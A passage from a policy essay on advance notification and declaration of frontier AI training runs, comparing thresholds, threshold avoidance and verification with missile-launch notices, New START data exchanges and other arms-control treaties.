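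This is a system of permits, which the missile agreements never attempted for launches. The joint body would approve a set of small changes to the training procedure in advance, and the government concerned would report each one when it happened. A notification system without permits could adapt this idea to deal with long runs whose plans change partway through. The two sides could agree in advance which changes need a new message, such as an increase of more than half in the planned compute, and leave the rest unreported.

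Penalties in the draft begin with diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions and could extend to directly disrupting a project. Scher and colleagues concede that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and that inspections could leak sensitive information. They suggest working toward it in stages, starting with measures to build confidence and openness. A simple advance notice of training runs could be one of those first measures.

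The table sets these schemes beside the 1988 agreement.

| Scheme | Trigger | Timing | Content | Recipient | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 launch agreement | Any ICBM or SLBM launch | At least 24 hours before | Date, launch area, impact area | The other government | None |
| EU AI Act, Article 52 | More than 10^25 FLOP, reached or expected | Within two weeks of reaching or foreseeing it | Estimated compute and method | European Commission | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
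| US proposed rule, 2024 (never in force) | Run above 10^26 operations, current or planned within six months | Every quarter | Planned and current runs, then answers to questions | Commerce Department | Up to $10,000, a year in prison, or both |
| California SB 53 and New York RAISE Act | No notice of a run | – | – | – | – |
| Belfield's list | A frontier training run | Before the start | Up to eight items | The public or governments, depending on the item | None |
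| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | More than 10^22 FLOP; ban above 10^24 | Before the start, with approval | All code and data, estimated compute | Joint technical body, which informs the US and China | From sanctions to disruption of the project |

### A notice for the example run

None of these schemes copies the short message of 1988, but one that does would be easy to write. Suppose the company in the example plans to start on 10 March 2027. The start date would correspond to the launch date, and the country to the launch area. The planned compute would correspond to the impact area, because the receiver would use it to judge how seriously to take the event. An end date has no counterpart in the 1988 message, but testers and regulators would want one.

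| Field | Entry | What a rival developer learns | What a thief or saboteur learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | 10 March 2027, or up to 14 days later | A large new model is on the way | When there will be a run to disrupt |
| Place | United States | Very little | Too little to choose a target |
| Planned compute | 5.0 × 10^26 FLOP | The approximate cost, and a rough idea of the model's strength | Roughly how valuable the finished model may be |
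| Expected end | 2 August 2027 | The earliest likely release; with the compute, the number of chips | When there will be a finished model to steal |

The 14-day period replaces the four-day rule for missiles and allows for faults in new equipment. The company would not have to explain a delay within that period.

Planned compute looks harmless, but a competitor can get a good deal from it. If it assumes ordinary chips with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second and a utilisation of 0.4, it can divide:

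5 × 10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^12 chip-seconds, or about 350 million chip-hours.

At an assumed rent of $2 an hour per chip, the run costs about $700 million, so the competitor now knows roughly how much its rival is willing to spend on one model.

Adding the end date could help a saboteur find the site, even if the notice names only a country. The same 350 million chip-hours spread over 145 days means about 100,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.5 kilowatts, including its cooling and other equipment, the site needs about 150 megawatts. The company may own or rent few sites that large, so a saboteur with satellite photographs could narrow down the location. A run spread across several sites would be harder to place.

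A thief would gain the most at the end of the run, when the copied parameters carry the whole benefit of the training. A saboteur has a wider choice of times. Companies save copies of a model as it trains, so an interruption in the third month need not destroy the first two months of work, but damage to the chips or power supply could still delay the model considerably.

The shortest useful notice would leave out the end date and give the compute as a range, for example between 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP. A receiver could still tell that the run was among the largest. The cost estimate above would then range from about $140 million to $1.4 billion, so a competitor would learn much less. Testers would lose the date they need for planning, but the company could give it to them separately in confidence.

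### Who should receive it

Under the missile treaties, each government notified the other, but a company that trains a model could notify its own government, a foreign regulator, a joint international body or the public.

A company's own government is the easiest choice to receive notice of a training run. It can fine the company, it may already be protecting the data centre against spies, and it has the least interest in harming the run. In the American plan, the report went to the Commerce Department, which also enforces export controls on advanced chips. Belfield points out that a body with staff who test models could make more use of the reported date. He also argues that reports to governments or the public should not raise competition concerns, whereas private exchanges among a few chosen companies might.

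The European rule already requires some notices to cross borders. It applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever it is based, so an American developer may have to notify the European Commission about a training run in Texas. This is easier to accept than notifying the Chinese government, because the Commission can make notice a condition of selling in the EU. The Chinese government cannot set that condition for a developer that does not sell in China.

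An exchange of notices between governments would depend on companies first reporting their training runs to their own governments. Each government could then pass on a shorter notice than the one it received. Relying on company reports adds a weakness that missile notices do not have. If a company hid a run and the other government later found out, that government could not easily tell whether the company's government had lied or had been deceived itself.

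Whoever receives the notices will also have a calendar of the whole industry's planned training runs. A spy would find that calendar more useful than any one developer's files, which is another reason to keep the notices short.

In September 2026, the two largest AI powers gained a possible route for advance notices of training runs. Axios (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that Washington had announced a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue after a summit between President Trump and President Xi. The next exchange was due by November, and no further meeting had been reported by early October. An incident channel is for telling the other side that something has gone wrong, such as an AI system attacking computers abroad. An ordinary training run is not an incident, and neither government is known to have said that the channel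 would carry notices of planned runs. The two governments could add such notices later, as Washington and Moscow did with their centers, but they would first have to agree on a threshold and on what to send.

### Whether notice would speed up a race

The main objection to advance notices is that they could make the competition worse. Governments might answer a large run with a larger one, and Belfield notes that companies that know a rival's training date could change their own plans to beat it. Nobody has been able to measure this effect, because the European notices are confidential and the American rule never came into force.

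The harm a notice does depends on what the rival already knew. Belfield argues that secrecy about the site will matter less over time, because a data centre drawing a gigawatt is hard to hide and makes economic sense only for training a leading model. The claim about hiding is persuasive, but the economic claim is doubtful, since a company with enough customers could use such a site to run finished models for them. A satellite photograph therefore shows only that the company could be training a large model. The notice confirms that it is, and that confirmation is what might make the rival react.

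A notice can also reassure a government that suspected a larger training run, but only if the government believes it. A developer that wanted its rivals to relax would have a reason to understate the run's size.

The three usual ways to reduce the harm do not work equally well against every rival. Limiting the notice to a few broad fields helps against all of them, but only if someone has checked what the fields reveal in combination, as with the compute and the end date. Confidential handling works against competing companies but fails when the recipient is the rival. Even the European arrangement has a gap. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of the models in the stricter class, with protection for trade secrets, but does not say how soon after a notice a model must appear. If the Commission listed a model that was still training, it would reveal what the confidential notice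 had protected.

A government could give rivals the least to react to by announcing a training run only when it ends or when the model is released. But the receiver would then get no warning and could not rule out that the sender had written the announcement to fit the outcome. Cryptography can solve the second problem. Before the run, the sender puts the full notice through a hash function, which turns any text into a short code from which nobody can practically recover the text, and sends only the code. After the run, it sends the notice, and the receiver puts it through the same function. If the codes match, the sender wrote the notice before the run and has not changed it since.

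The sender has to add a long random number to the notice before calculating the code. Otherwise a rival could run every plausible date and amount of compute through the same function until one produced a matching code. Even then, the number of codes exchanged would show roughly how many runs each side was planning, unless both sides sent codes on a fixed schedule and included some for runs that did not exist.

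A sealed notice of this kind would suit two governments that want a reliable record of each other's runs more than advance warning of them. It would not tell testers and security agencies the date, which they need to know beforehand, so the company would still have to tell them in confidence. A matching code would prove only that the sender had settled on the figures before the run began, not that they were true.

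## Which events must be declared, and how thresholds are avoided

A duty to notify covers only the events that fit its definition. According to the Federation of American Scientists, SALT II's rule exempted a single ICBM launch within a country's own territory but not several launches together. A government could therefore have fired two missiles across its own territory without notice by launching them a day apart. The exemption would have helped the Soviet Union more than the United States, because the Soviet Union could test an ICBM at long range within its own borders, while American test missiles flew out over the Pacific.

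The 1988 agreement ended this exemption by covering every ICBM and SLBM launch. It still left out shorter-range missiles, including some that fly almost as far as an ICBM and look much like one on radar. The December 2000 memorandum, which never took effect, would have defined the event by the missile's flight instead of its type. According to Alberque and colleagues, it covered any ballistic missile that travelled more than 500 kilometres and climbed higher than 500 kilometres. The other side can measure both distances by radar, but it has to rely partly on the owner's word for a missile's maximum range.

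### What India and Pakistan left out

India and Pakistan signed their own agreement on 3 October 2005. The *Agreement Between the Republic of India and the Islamic Republic of Pakistan*, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs, requires each country to give the other at least three days' notice of a five-day window in which it plans to test a missile. The attached form has blanks for the dates but none for the place. The sender affirms only that the launch site is at least 40 kilometres from the border and the planned impact area at least 75. Anyone who wants the location has to look at the separate warnings each country must issue to ships and aircraft.

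The duty covers any "land or sea launched, surface-to-surface ballistic missile". This excludes cruise missiles, which fly under power all the way to the target, and missiles aimed at aircraft or satellites. Both governments were testing excluded weapons. Arms Control Today's *India, Pakistan Sign Missile Notification Pact* reports that Pakistan had flown its first cruise missile less than two months before the signing, and that India tested two surface-to-air missiles on the day of the signing. A Pakistani embassy official told the magazine that both sides had reservations about going further, so the gaps were probably deliberate.

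It is less clear whether the agreement covers submarine launches. Alberque and colleagues read "surface-to-surface" as excluding a missile fired from under water, though not one fired from a submarine on the surface. The words "sea launched" could support the opposite reading, and the agreement defines neither term. In interviews between 2022 and 2025, senior officials in both capitals complained that the other side had failed to announce launches, including SLBM tests. Some of these complaints may be disputes about the definition, because a government that counts underwater launches will record a missed notice when the other government believes none was required.

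On 9 March 2022, India accidentally launched a BrahMos cruise missile, which flew more than 100 kilometres into Pakistani airspace and crashed. An accident can't be announced in advance, but India would not have had to give notice of a planned BrahMos test either. India did not alert Pakistan through its hotlines and acknowledged the launch only 48 hours later, at a press conference. Alberque and colleagues rank this among the most serious recent crises between the two countries.

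### The Oreshnik notice

The limits of the 1988 agreement mattered on 21 November 2024, when Russia fired the Oreshnik missile at the Ukrainian city of Dnipro. A Pentagon spokeswoman confirmed that Russia had given the United States brief warning through the nuclear risk reduction channels, according to the US Department of Defense's *Russians Launch New Missile at Dnipro* (2024). The 1988 agreement requires 24 hours' notice, but Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said the warning came 30 minutes before launch, according to TASS's *Kremlin clarifies notification process for Oreshnik missile launch*.

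Peskov argued that the agreement did not apply, because the Oreshnik is an intermediate-range missile. He said an automatic system had sent the warning. Two days later, in TASS's *Russia acted responsibly in warning US about Oreshnik missile launch, Kremlin says*, he presented the warning as a responsible act that no document had required. His first account weakens the second, since Russia can hardly take much credit for a message its system would have sent anyway.

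His legal claim is better supported. The 1988 agreement gives no minimum range for an ICBM, but the usual figure is 5,500 kilometres. CSIS, a Washington think tank, gives the Oreshnik a range of 3,500 to 5,470 kilometres, so even its highest estimate is 30 kilometres below that figure. The Pentagon also called the missile intermediate-range.

However, the Pentagon added that Russia had based the Oreshnik on the RS-26, which Russia had described as an ICBM. The War Zone's *The Story Of Russia's Secretive RS-26 Intermediate Range Ballistic Missile* (2024) traces that label to a test in May 2012, when the RS-26 flew an intercontinental distance, though observers widely assumed that it carried a light payload or none. Later tests strongly suggested that it could not fly so far with a real warhead. Russia had a reason to want the longer range on record, because the INF Treaty banned ground-launched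 missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. Diploweb's *Possible Portrait of the Russian Oreshnik Missile Fired at Ukraine* adds that Russia declared the RS-26 as an ICBM under New START.

If the Oreshnik is essentially an RS-26, Russia called nearly the same missile an ICBM while the INF Treaty was in force and an intermediate-range missile after the treaty collapsed in 2019, with each label keeping it outside a rule. But the relationship between the two designs is uncertain, and Alberque and colleagues found no accusation that either side had broken the 1988 agreement, so the notice was most likely voluntary. Under the 2000 memorandum, the flight itself would have determined whether Russia had to give notice. The launch site was about 800 kilometres from Dnipro, so Russia would have owed a notice if it planned for the missile to climb above 500 kilometres.

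Half an hour's notice was enough to keep American officers from mistaking the launch for a nuclear attack, provided the Washington center passed the message on at once. A full notice in the 1988 form would have disclosed the impact area a day ahead. Disclosing it does little harm before a test but could warn the target of a strike.

Because the notice was voluntary, nobody could count on getting another. Russia fired another Oreshnik at the Lviv region of Ukraine on 8 January 2026, and it was unclear whether Russia had told Washington first, according to Long War Journal's *Russia uses new Oreshnik missile for second time in Ukraine* (2026). By June, Russia had used the missile again in a massive strike, and Ukraine's air force was warning of a further launch (Orlova, *Russia May Launch Oreshnik Missile at Ukraine on Friday, Air Force Warns*, 2026).

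### Where a training run begins and ends

The beginning of a training run is harder to identify than that of a missile launch. A company can halt a run for a month, change the data and continue from the last saved copy of the model. It can also take a model it finished a year ago and train it further.

If a rule defined a run as one unbroken computation, a company could split a run of 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP into two runs of 6 × 10^24 FLOP, stay below a 10^25 threshold both times, and end up with the same model. SALT II would have let a government avoid giving notice in much the same way, by firing its missiles one at a time.

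A rule can prevent this by counting all the compute that went into a model's parameters, rather than only the compute for a single run. The EU's AI Act does this by applying its threshold to the "cumulative" compute used for training. According to a recital in the Act's explanatory introduction, this covers the compute for all activities meant to improve the model before release, including pretraining, fine-tuning (shorter training that adapts the model afterwards) and generating synthetic data (training material produced by an AI model).

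Suppose a company uses 9 × 10^24 FLOP for pretraining and 4 × 10^24 for later training. Neither stage passes the 10^25 threshold, but the total is 1.3 × 10^25, so the company has to declare the model only if the rule adds the stages together.

Even a rule that adds the stages' compute together must specify what counts toward the later stage. Much of the later training is now reinforcement learning, in which the model makes many attempts at a problem, software or another model scores them, and the company adjusts the parameters to make good attempts more likely. Producing the attempts can take more compute than the adjustments. If it takes 3.2 × 10^24 of the 4 × 10^24 FLOP here, leaving it out changes whether the run must be declared.

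| What the rule counts | Total | Above 10^25 FLOP? |
|---|---|---|
| The largest single stage | 9 × 10^24 | No |
| Pretraining and the later adjustments, without the attempts | 9.8 × 10^24 | No |
| Both stages in full | 1.3 × 10^25 | Yes |

Erben and colleagues recommend counting all computation that directly contributes to parameter updates in the released model, and excluding an item only under clear criteria. The attempts should count under this rule, since the company calculates the updates from them. A company could still argue that the attempts it discarded did not contribute "directly", so the rule would need to address them explicitly.

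When notice is due also depends on when the company decides to add reinforcement learning. If it planned both stages from the start, its estimate before pretraining would already be above the threshold. If it decided on the second stage only after seeing the pretrained model, it would have to give notice from that point, with 9 × 10^24 FLOP already used. A company that wanted to delay its notice would therefore have a reason to leave the second stage out of its written plan.

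### Models built on other models

A different company may also carry out the second stage. Many developers publish their models' parameters, and anyone with enough chips can train those models further. Under the Commission's guidelines, a company that modifies someone else's model generally becomes responsible for a new model if the modification uses more than a third as much compute as the original training. In the example, 4 × 10^24 is 44% of 9 × 10^24, so a second company that did the later training would exceed this threshold.

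If the second company used 2.9 × 10^24 FLOP instead, it would stay just under a third of the original model's compute. The modified model would have been trained with 1.19 × 10^25 FLOP in total, but the first company would have stopped below the threshold and the second would not have made a new model under the one-third test. The Commission treats the test as an indication and not a fixed limit, so it could still hold the second company responsible. A treaty between states would need a firmer rule, because no common authority could decide such cases.

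When the same company keeps working on its own model, the guidelines count the compute from that later work toward the model's total. This prevents the company from avoiding the threshold by splitting up the training, but a company that updates one model for years will eventually pass any threshold, even if every update is small. Erben and colleagues point out that frequent updates make it hard to tell a new model from a modified one. A notification rule would therefore also have to specify how much added compute requires another notice.

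Distillation makes the sum harder still. Here a company trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, and the smaller model picks up much of the larger one's ability at a fraction of the cost. Take the model from the example run, with 10^12 parameters and 5 × 10^26 FLOP of training. If it writes 10^12 tokens of text, at two operations per parameter for each token, this takes

2 × 10^12 × 10^12 = 2 × 10^24 FLOP.

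Training a smaller model of 5 × 10^10 parameters on that text takes

6 × 5 × 10^10 × 10^12 = 3 × 10^23 FLOP.

The smaller model's total is then 3 × 10^23 if only its own training counts, and 2.3 × 10^24 if generating the text also counts, as it does under the EU recital. Both totals are below 10^25. The recital is unclear on whether the larger model's training should count too. If it did, the total would be slightly above 5 × 10^26.

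When a developer trains a model to copy a larger one, counting the larger model's training compute toward the threshold would make every copy look like a large training run, even if the copying itself took little compute. A company that used a competitor's model also might not know how much compute went into it. Leaving that compute out would let a capable model appear without notice, but it seems more workable for advance notices, as long as the rule also covers the larger model. In an agreement between two states, this approach would fail if the larger model came from a country outside the agreement.

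### Spreading a run over many sites

A company can also split a training run across several sites. Each site trains a copy of the model on a different part of the data, and the sites regularly combine their changes. This makes no legal difference under a rule based on the compute used to train a model, because all the work goes into the same model. Splitting the run does matter when a rule applies to clusters of chips, or when an outsider has to find a run that nobody declared.

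*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) treats undeclared runs and undeclared data centres as separate violations because different methods detect them. Satellites can find a large building that gives off heat, and its energy use gives a rough estimate of how much its chips compute. Both methods work less well when the compute is spread over smaller sites. The example run needs about 150 megawatts at one site, but only 15 at each of ten, which is easier to disguise as ordinary computing. Inspectors can count the chips at a site, but Wasil and colleagues think detecting a forbidden run would probably also require the chips' activity logs.

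The draft treaty from MIRI's technical governance team had a gap of this kind. It required governments to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100 chips. Chips counted as one cluster if they were in the same place, had connections faster than 25 gigabits per second, or worked together over a network, so secretly linking thousands of small sites was already illegal. But MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that if inspectors found one of the sites, its owner could deny any connection with the rest.

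MIRI responds by proposing a memory limit as well, which would require a site to register if it had more than 1,280 gigabytes of the fast memory attached to AI chips, the amount on 16 H100s. This would cover sites that use slower chips with plenty of memory. An A100, an older Nvidia chip, can have as much memory as an H100, 80 gigabytes, but is less than a third as fast, so a site could have about 50 of them under the speed limit but only 16 under the memory limit. MIRI calculates that the memory limit would nearly double the cost of a secret run and require five times as many sites.

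Spreading a training run across tens of thousands of sites would raise the chance of discovery, because technicians would have to set up and maintain the sites, and any of them could report the operation. American and Chinese officials could also demand surprise inspections, although the owner could disguise the network traffic. MIRI believes that these measures, together with chip tracking, would make it highly unlikely that such a run stayed secret.

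That confidence depends partly on a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments to untested scales. It also depends on the whole treaty being in force. An agreement that required only notices would have no inspections or chip register, so it would rely mainly on technicians coming forward.

### How well compute tracks capability

Training compute was always a rough proxy for capability, and Erben and colleagues write that the link between pretraining compute and capability has weakened. Companies once got most of their gains from larger pretraining runs. They now also train on the output of other models, use reinforcement learning, and let a finished model compute for longer before it answers. This last method uses no training compute, so a training-compute threshold cannot capture the gain.

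In 2025, OpenAI released GPT-4.5 and, about five months later, GPT-5. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in computing and AI, estimated that GPT-5 probably used less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch attributed this to OpenAI shifting its effort towards reinforcement learning, where extra compute was bringing larger gains than in pretraining. If the estimate is right, a threshold between the two totals would have covered GPT-4.5 but not the more capable GPT-5.

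A capable model can also stay below the European threshold altogether. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported that its V3 model, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the formula from the model's size, this comes to

6 × 3.7 × 10^10 × 1.48 × 10^13 ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP,

or about a third of 10^25. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, which it had built by training V3 further, and its own tests placed R1 close to OpenAI's o1, then one of the strongest models available.

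This evidence is a serious problem for a law that judges a model's danger by its compute. Erben and colleagues recommend using compute only to pick out the 10 to 20 most advanced models for closer attention. GPT-4.5 and GPT-5 almost certainly both used more than 10^25 FLOP, so a threshold at that level would have caught both, whichever used more. R1 is the harder case, because nobody would have received a notice of it.

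The EU can change its threshold as technology develops. Cheaper chips are bringing more unremarkable models above 10^25, while better training methods let a growing number of capable models stay below it. Raising the threshold would reduce the first problem but worsen the second, and lowering it would do the reverse.

### Spending, expected capability and cluster size

A trigger based on what the model is expected to do would address the criticism most directly. The AI Act similarly lets the Commission put an existing model below 10^25 FLOP in the stricter class because of its abilities or the number of people it reaches. Before a run, though, the receiver would depend on the developer's forecast, and a developer could avoid giving notice by forecasting a weak model. If the model turned out strong, the developer could say, perhaps truthfully, that it was surprised.

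Planned spending is easier to document, because a company has to budget for a large run well before it starts. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of over $100 million. At $2 an hour per chip, a run just over 10^26 operations on the chips in the example costs about $140 million, so the bill would have covered it. If the price fell to $1 an hour, the same run would cost $70 million and would not have been covered. Spending is even harder to compare between countries, because a government may subsidise the chips or the electricity.

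Spending and compute leave records, which is an advantage over a forecast of capability. Erben and colleagues note that a third party, such as the company that rents out the chips, could check a compute figure without seeing the developer's secrets. Cumulative compute therefore still seems the best trigger for an advance notice, provided the rule lists the later stages it includes.

Cluster size is the easiest trigger for an outsider to check. Biden's 2023 order also required reports on any computing cluster in a single data centre with fast internal connections and a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. The 100,000 chips in the example, at 10^15 operations per second each, exactly reach this threshold, and moving some of them to a second data centre would bring the cluster below it. Cluster size is also a poor signal that a particular run is about to begin, because a large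 cluster may not be training anything. But a large cluster exists before any run starts on it and stays in place for years, so governments could put it on a standing list of sites and require notices only for individual runs.

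## Standing declarations and updates under New START

Part Two of New START's protocol set out what each side had to declare for the standing list, and Part Four set out when. The US government's article-by-article analysis, *New START ABA*, explains both parts.

### What each side listed

The list began with the totals for the treaty's three caps. Below these, each side broke down its ICBMs, SLBMs and heavy bombers by base. It gave each silo's coordinates to the nearest minute (about 1.9 kilometres of latitude), close enough for an analyst to find the silo on a satellite photograph. The list also covered storage sites, repair plants, test ranges and factories.

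The declarations then gave technical data, including each missile type's length, diameter, weight and number of stages. A separate part listed which sites were open to inspection and which were not, along with the airports where inspectors would arrive. Three dashes in an entry meant that the country had no such item, and three asterisks meant that the item existed and the data would follow. A government therefore could not leave a line blank and later claim that it had meant one or the other.

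Some weapons move often, which makes it hard to say where they belong. Each air base therefore had two lists of bombers, those assigned to it and those currently there, and only the first counted toward the limits. A submarine in a long overhaul stayed on the list of its home base. The negotiators chose this rule to keep inspectors out of shipyards, where they might see secret equipment, and found it acceptable because satellites could usually track submarines.

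### The first exchange and the updates

The two governments had to send their first full lists within 45 days of the treaty taking effect. The deadline was 22 March 2011, with data as of 5 February, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Aggregate Numbers of Strategic Offensive Arms* (2011). Air & Space Forces Magazine's *START Counting* reported the totals, shown here beside the limits that applied from February 2018.

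| | Limit | United States | Russia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployed missiles and bombers | 700 | 882 | 521 |
| Warheads counted on them | 1,550 | 1,800 | 1,537 |
| All launchers and bombers | 800 | 1,124 | 865 |

The treaty barred the United States from publishing Russia's detailed data, according to the research website Russian Strategic Nuclear Forces (2023), although it normally released an unclassified version of its own list on request. A government that received the other side's figures was not bound to accept them and could dispute them later.

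Each side renewed the whole list every six months, with data as of 1 March and 1 September, and had 30 days to send it. In between, it had to report changes within five days, except changes in warhead numbers, because crews can add or remove warheads without moving the missile. If a crew took a warhead off a missile on 2 March, the other side might not see the change in the declared totals until the end of September.

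The United States and Russia exchanged about 1,800 notices in the first year, Air & Space Forces Magazine reported, citing a State Department release. The State Department counted 25,449 by 1 February 2023, or nearly six a day over twelve years. When it began withholding U.S. notices, the State Department (2023) explained that most notices were meant to help each side check the other's compliance, especially in combination with inspections.

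### A notice field by field

The notices followed numbered formats, which the U.S. Department of Defense has published. The example below is Format 3, the general notice of a change, filled in for an invented Russian missile, number 417, as a crew loads it into a silo.

| Field | Invented entry |
|---|---|
| Identification | RNC/SOA 14-0212/3 |
| References | Number of the notice reporting the missile's arrival at the base |
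| Type and category of item | ICBM, with its type and any variant |
| Location of change | Name and coordinates of the base |
| Submarine name | Not applicable |
| Launcher and its coordinates | Silo 6, with coordinates |
| Unique identifiers | Deployed: 417 |
| Change in number, and new total | +01; 40 |
| Facility changed | Not applicable |
| Date of change | 12-MAY-2014 |
| Remarks | Reason for the change, if necessary |
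| End of message | Identification number again |

The first code means that the message concerned this treaty and was Russia's 212th notice of 2014, in Format 3. The numbers ran in sequence, so a clerk in Washington who received number 213 but not number 212 would know that a message was missing. The references linked each notice to earlier ones about the same event. If something was unclear, the receiver had to ask about it in another notice, and the sender had to answer.

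Format 3 had room for two changes at once. In this case, the second block would reduce the base's count of non-deployed missiles by one, since 417 had been in storage there.

### One missile from factory to scrap

Missile 417 burns solid fuel, so Russia had to send the first notification about it at least 48 hours before it left the factory. This notification, called Format 9, listed the missile's type and number, the factory's coordinates and the date of departure. The advance notice gave the United States time to point a satellite at the factory gate.

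The journey to the base could take up to 30 days. Within five days of the missile's arrival, Russia reported one more non-deployed missile there. When the crew loaded it into the silo, Russia sent the notice shown above.

Suppose a fault appears four years later. The crew lifts the missile out of the silo, and within five days Russia has to report one fewer deployed missile at the base. Once the missile reaches the repair plant, Russia sends another notice adding it to the plant's list. When the missile returns to the base, Russia sends the same notices in reverse.

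Russia could use the missile in a flight test at the end of its service life. It would give notice of the launch at least a day ahead, as under the 1988 agreement. If the two sides might exchange telemetry from the flight, New START also required the notice to include the broadcast frequencies and type of modulation, which kept part of what START I had added. The launch removed the missile from the count, and a final Format 3 notification recorded the removal.

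If Russia scrapped the missile instead, it would send three notifications, first of its intention to eliminate the missile, then of the start of work and the method chosen, and finally of completion. The treaty allowed three ways to eliminate a solid-fuelled missile: blowing up the first stage, burning out its fuel or washing the fuel out. After burning, workers had to cut a hole at least a metre wide in the empty casing or cut the casing in two. The remains then normally lay in the open for 60 days so that satellites could photograph them, and American inspectors could examine them during the first 30 days.

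### How the parts checked one another

Inspectors and satellite analysts compared what they saw with the current list, meaning the last full update plus every notice since. Because a notice was due within five days of a change, a photograph of an empty silo on Monday was not evidence of cheating if the notice could still arrive on Friday.

Inspections removed some of this slack. The treaty allowed 18 a year, ten of them at bases with deployed weapons, according to the U.S. State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012). At a missile base, the host had to declare how many re-entry vehicles, the parts that carry warheads down to their targets, sat on each deployed missile. The inspectors then picked one missile and counted. If one missile in ten carried more than its owner declared, a single inspection had a 10% chance of finding one. Ten inspections would find at least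 one with a probability of

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 65%.

A cheating government also had to keep its declarations consistent. The numbers it gave inspectors at a base had to match the base's total in the last six-monthly update, except for differences explained by notices it had sent since, and a later satellite photograph could contradict those notices.

When Russia stopped sending data in 2023, it became clearer how much the list had added to satellite monitoring. In its *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* for 2024, the State Department expressed high confidence that Russia had not gone far above the limits that year, but it could not rule out a small excess in warheads. Russia's last update had listed 1,549 warheads, one below the limit, according to the Arms Control Association. American satellites could still reveal a large build-up, but the United States needed the declarations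 and inspections to judge whether Russia was a few warheads over. Even those would not have removed all uncertainty, according to the State Department's report.

### Launch tubes and bombers that Russia could not confirm

The worst dispute over the list concerned launchers and bombers that the United States had taken off it after converting them so that they could not use nuclear weapons. The Congressional Research Service writes that both countries completed their reductions by the deadline of 5 February 2018, but Russia disputed that the United States had done so.

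Russia's Foreign Ministry objected to the US conversion of 56 Trident launch tubes, four on each of 14 submarines, and 41 B-52H bombers. On the submarines, technicians reportedly removed the gas generators that push a missile out of its tube and bolted the hatches shut. The ministry said it could not confirm that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons, and it suspected that the United States could reverse the work. It also complained that the United States had dropped four training silos from the count by renaming them.

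The United States had declared exactly 800 launchers and bombers. If Russia was right about all three groups, the true figure was

800 + 56 + 41 + 4 = 901.

The United States replied that its conversions complied with the treaty and that the converted tubes and bombers could no longer use nuclear weapons. Years earlier, it had explained to the Senate in *New START ABA* that the training silos were not launchers under the new definition because nobody intended to launch missiles from them, although START I had counted them.

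Under the treaty, one side could not reject the other's method of conversion, but it had to be able to confirm the results. The United States could truthfully say that the tubes no longer worked, and Russia could truthfully say that it had no good way to confirm this. The treaty required the converted item to be incapable of using the weapons but did not say that the change had to be permanent, so Russia's complaint about reversibility is weaker than its complaint about confirmation.

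The parties never settled the matter. Agreeing on written criteria for a successful conversion before the first one took place would have helped more than another exhibition of a converted launch tube.

### Two opening lists that left things out

Each update starts from the first list, so an error in that list can last for years. Two other treaties show how a government could keep its opening figures low.

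The first was the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, which 22 states signed on 19 November 1990. It capped tanks, artillery and other heavy weapons between the Atlantic and the Ural Mountains, and required each state to destroy what it held above its share. In the two years before the signing, the Soviet Union moved more than 50,000 tanks, armoured vehicles and guns east of the Urals, outside the area the treaty would cover. This broke no rule because the treaty did not yet exist, and it greatly reduced what the Soviet Union had to destroy.

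In a second, more doubtful manoeuvre, the Soviet Union reassigned several army divisions to its navy as coastal defence troops and claimed that their weapons did not count. The other signatories rejected this, and the United States delayed ratification. In June 1991 the Soviet Union agreed to offset these weapons with equal cuts elsewhere. It also promised to destroy or convert 14,500 of the pieces of equipment it had moved beyond the Urals, roughly a quarter of the total.

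The INF Treaty of 1987 had a smaller gap that was harder to see. Its opening data, as of 1 November 1987, listed only the SS-23 missiles that the Soviet Union held and would have to destroy. In March 1990 East Germany disclosed that it had SS-23s, and Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria turned out to have them too. Moscow said it had handed the missiles over before signing the treaty, which bound only the Soviet Union and the United States. Washington accused Moscow of negotiating in bad faith.

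Western governments could watch tens of thousands of vehicles move east, and they had a good idea of the scale before they saw the Soviet figures. But they didn't learn of the few dozen SS-23s until more than two years after the signing, when the governments that owned them disclosed them. The missiles belonged to the armies of Soviet allies, at bases that the treaty did not open to American inspectors.

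### A standing list of data centres

A list for AI would cover data centres with enough chips for a large training run. An entry for the site of the example run might look like this.

| Field | Entry | How an outsider could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Location | Name and coordinates | Satellite photographs |
| Owners and users | Owner of the building, owner of the chips, companies renting them | Company records and contracts |
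| Chips | 100,000, each with a peak rate of 10^15 FLOP per second | Sales records, or a count on site |
| Power | 150 megawatts | Grid connection and cooling equipment |
| Network | Fast links between all the chips | Inspection |
| Date of the data | 1 March 2027 | – |

Chip owners need separate lines in the list because the company that trains a model often rents its chips. New START's double entry for bombers would also be useful. If an American company kept 20,000 chips in another country, the list could show them under both the United States and the host country but count them only once.

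Governments have already tried parts of such a list. The cluster reports under President Biden's revoked order would have given each cluster's location and computing power. The European Union has kept a database of data centres for energy policy since 2024. Operators of sites with at least 500 kilowatts of computing equipment report each site's location, owner and energy use every year, and the public sees only combined figures. The database does not include the number of AI chips at a site, and sites that serve only defence are exempt. It suggests that companies can tolerate a regular declaration of this sort.

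A list makes it possible to test the notice of a run. The notice for the example run gives a country, a total of 5 × 10^26 FLOP and an end date 145 days after the start. Suppose the largest site on that country's list has only 20,000 chips of the same kind, also running at 40% utilisation. That site would need

5 × 10^26 ÷ (20,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 6.25 × 10^7 seconds, or about 723 days.

The receiver could then ask whether the company was spreading the run over several listed sites or using one the country had not declared. Without the list, the receiver would have no reason to ask, because it would have nothing to compare the notice with.

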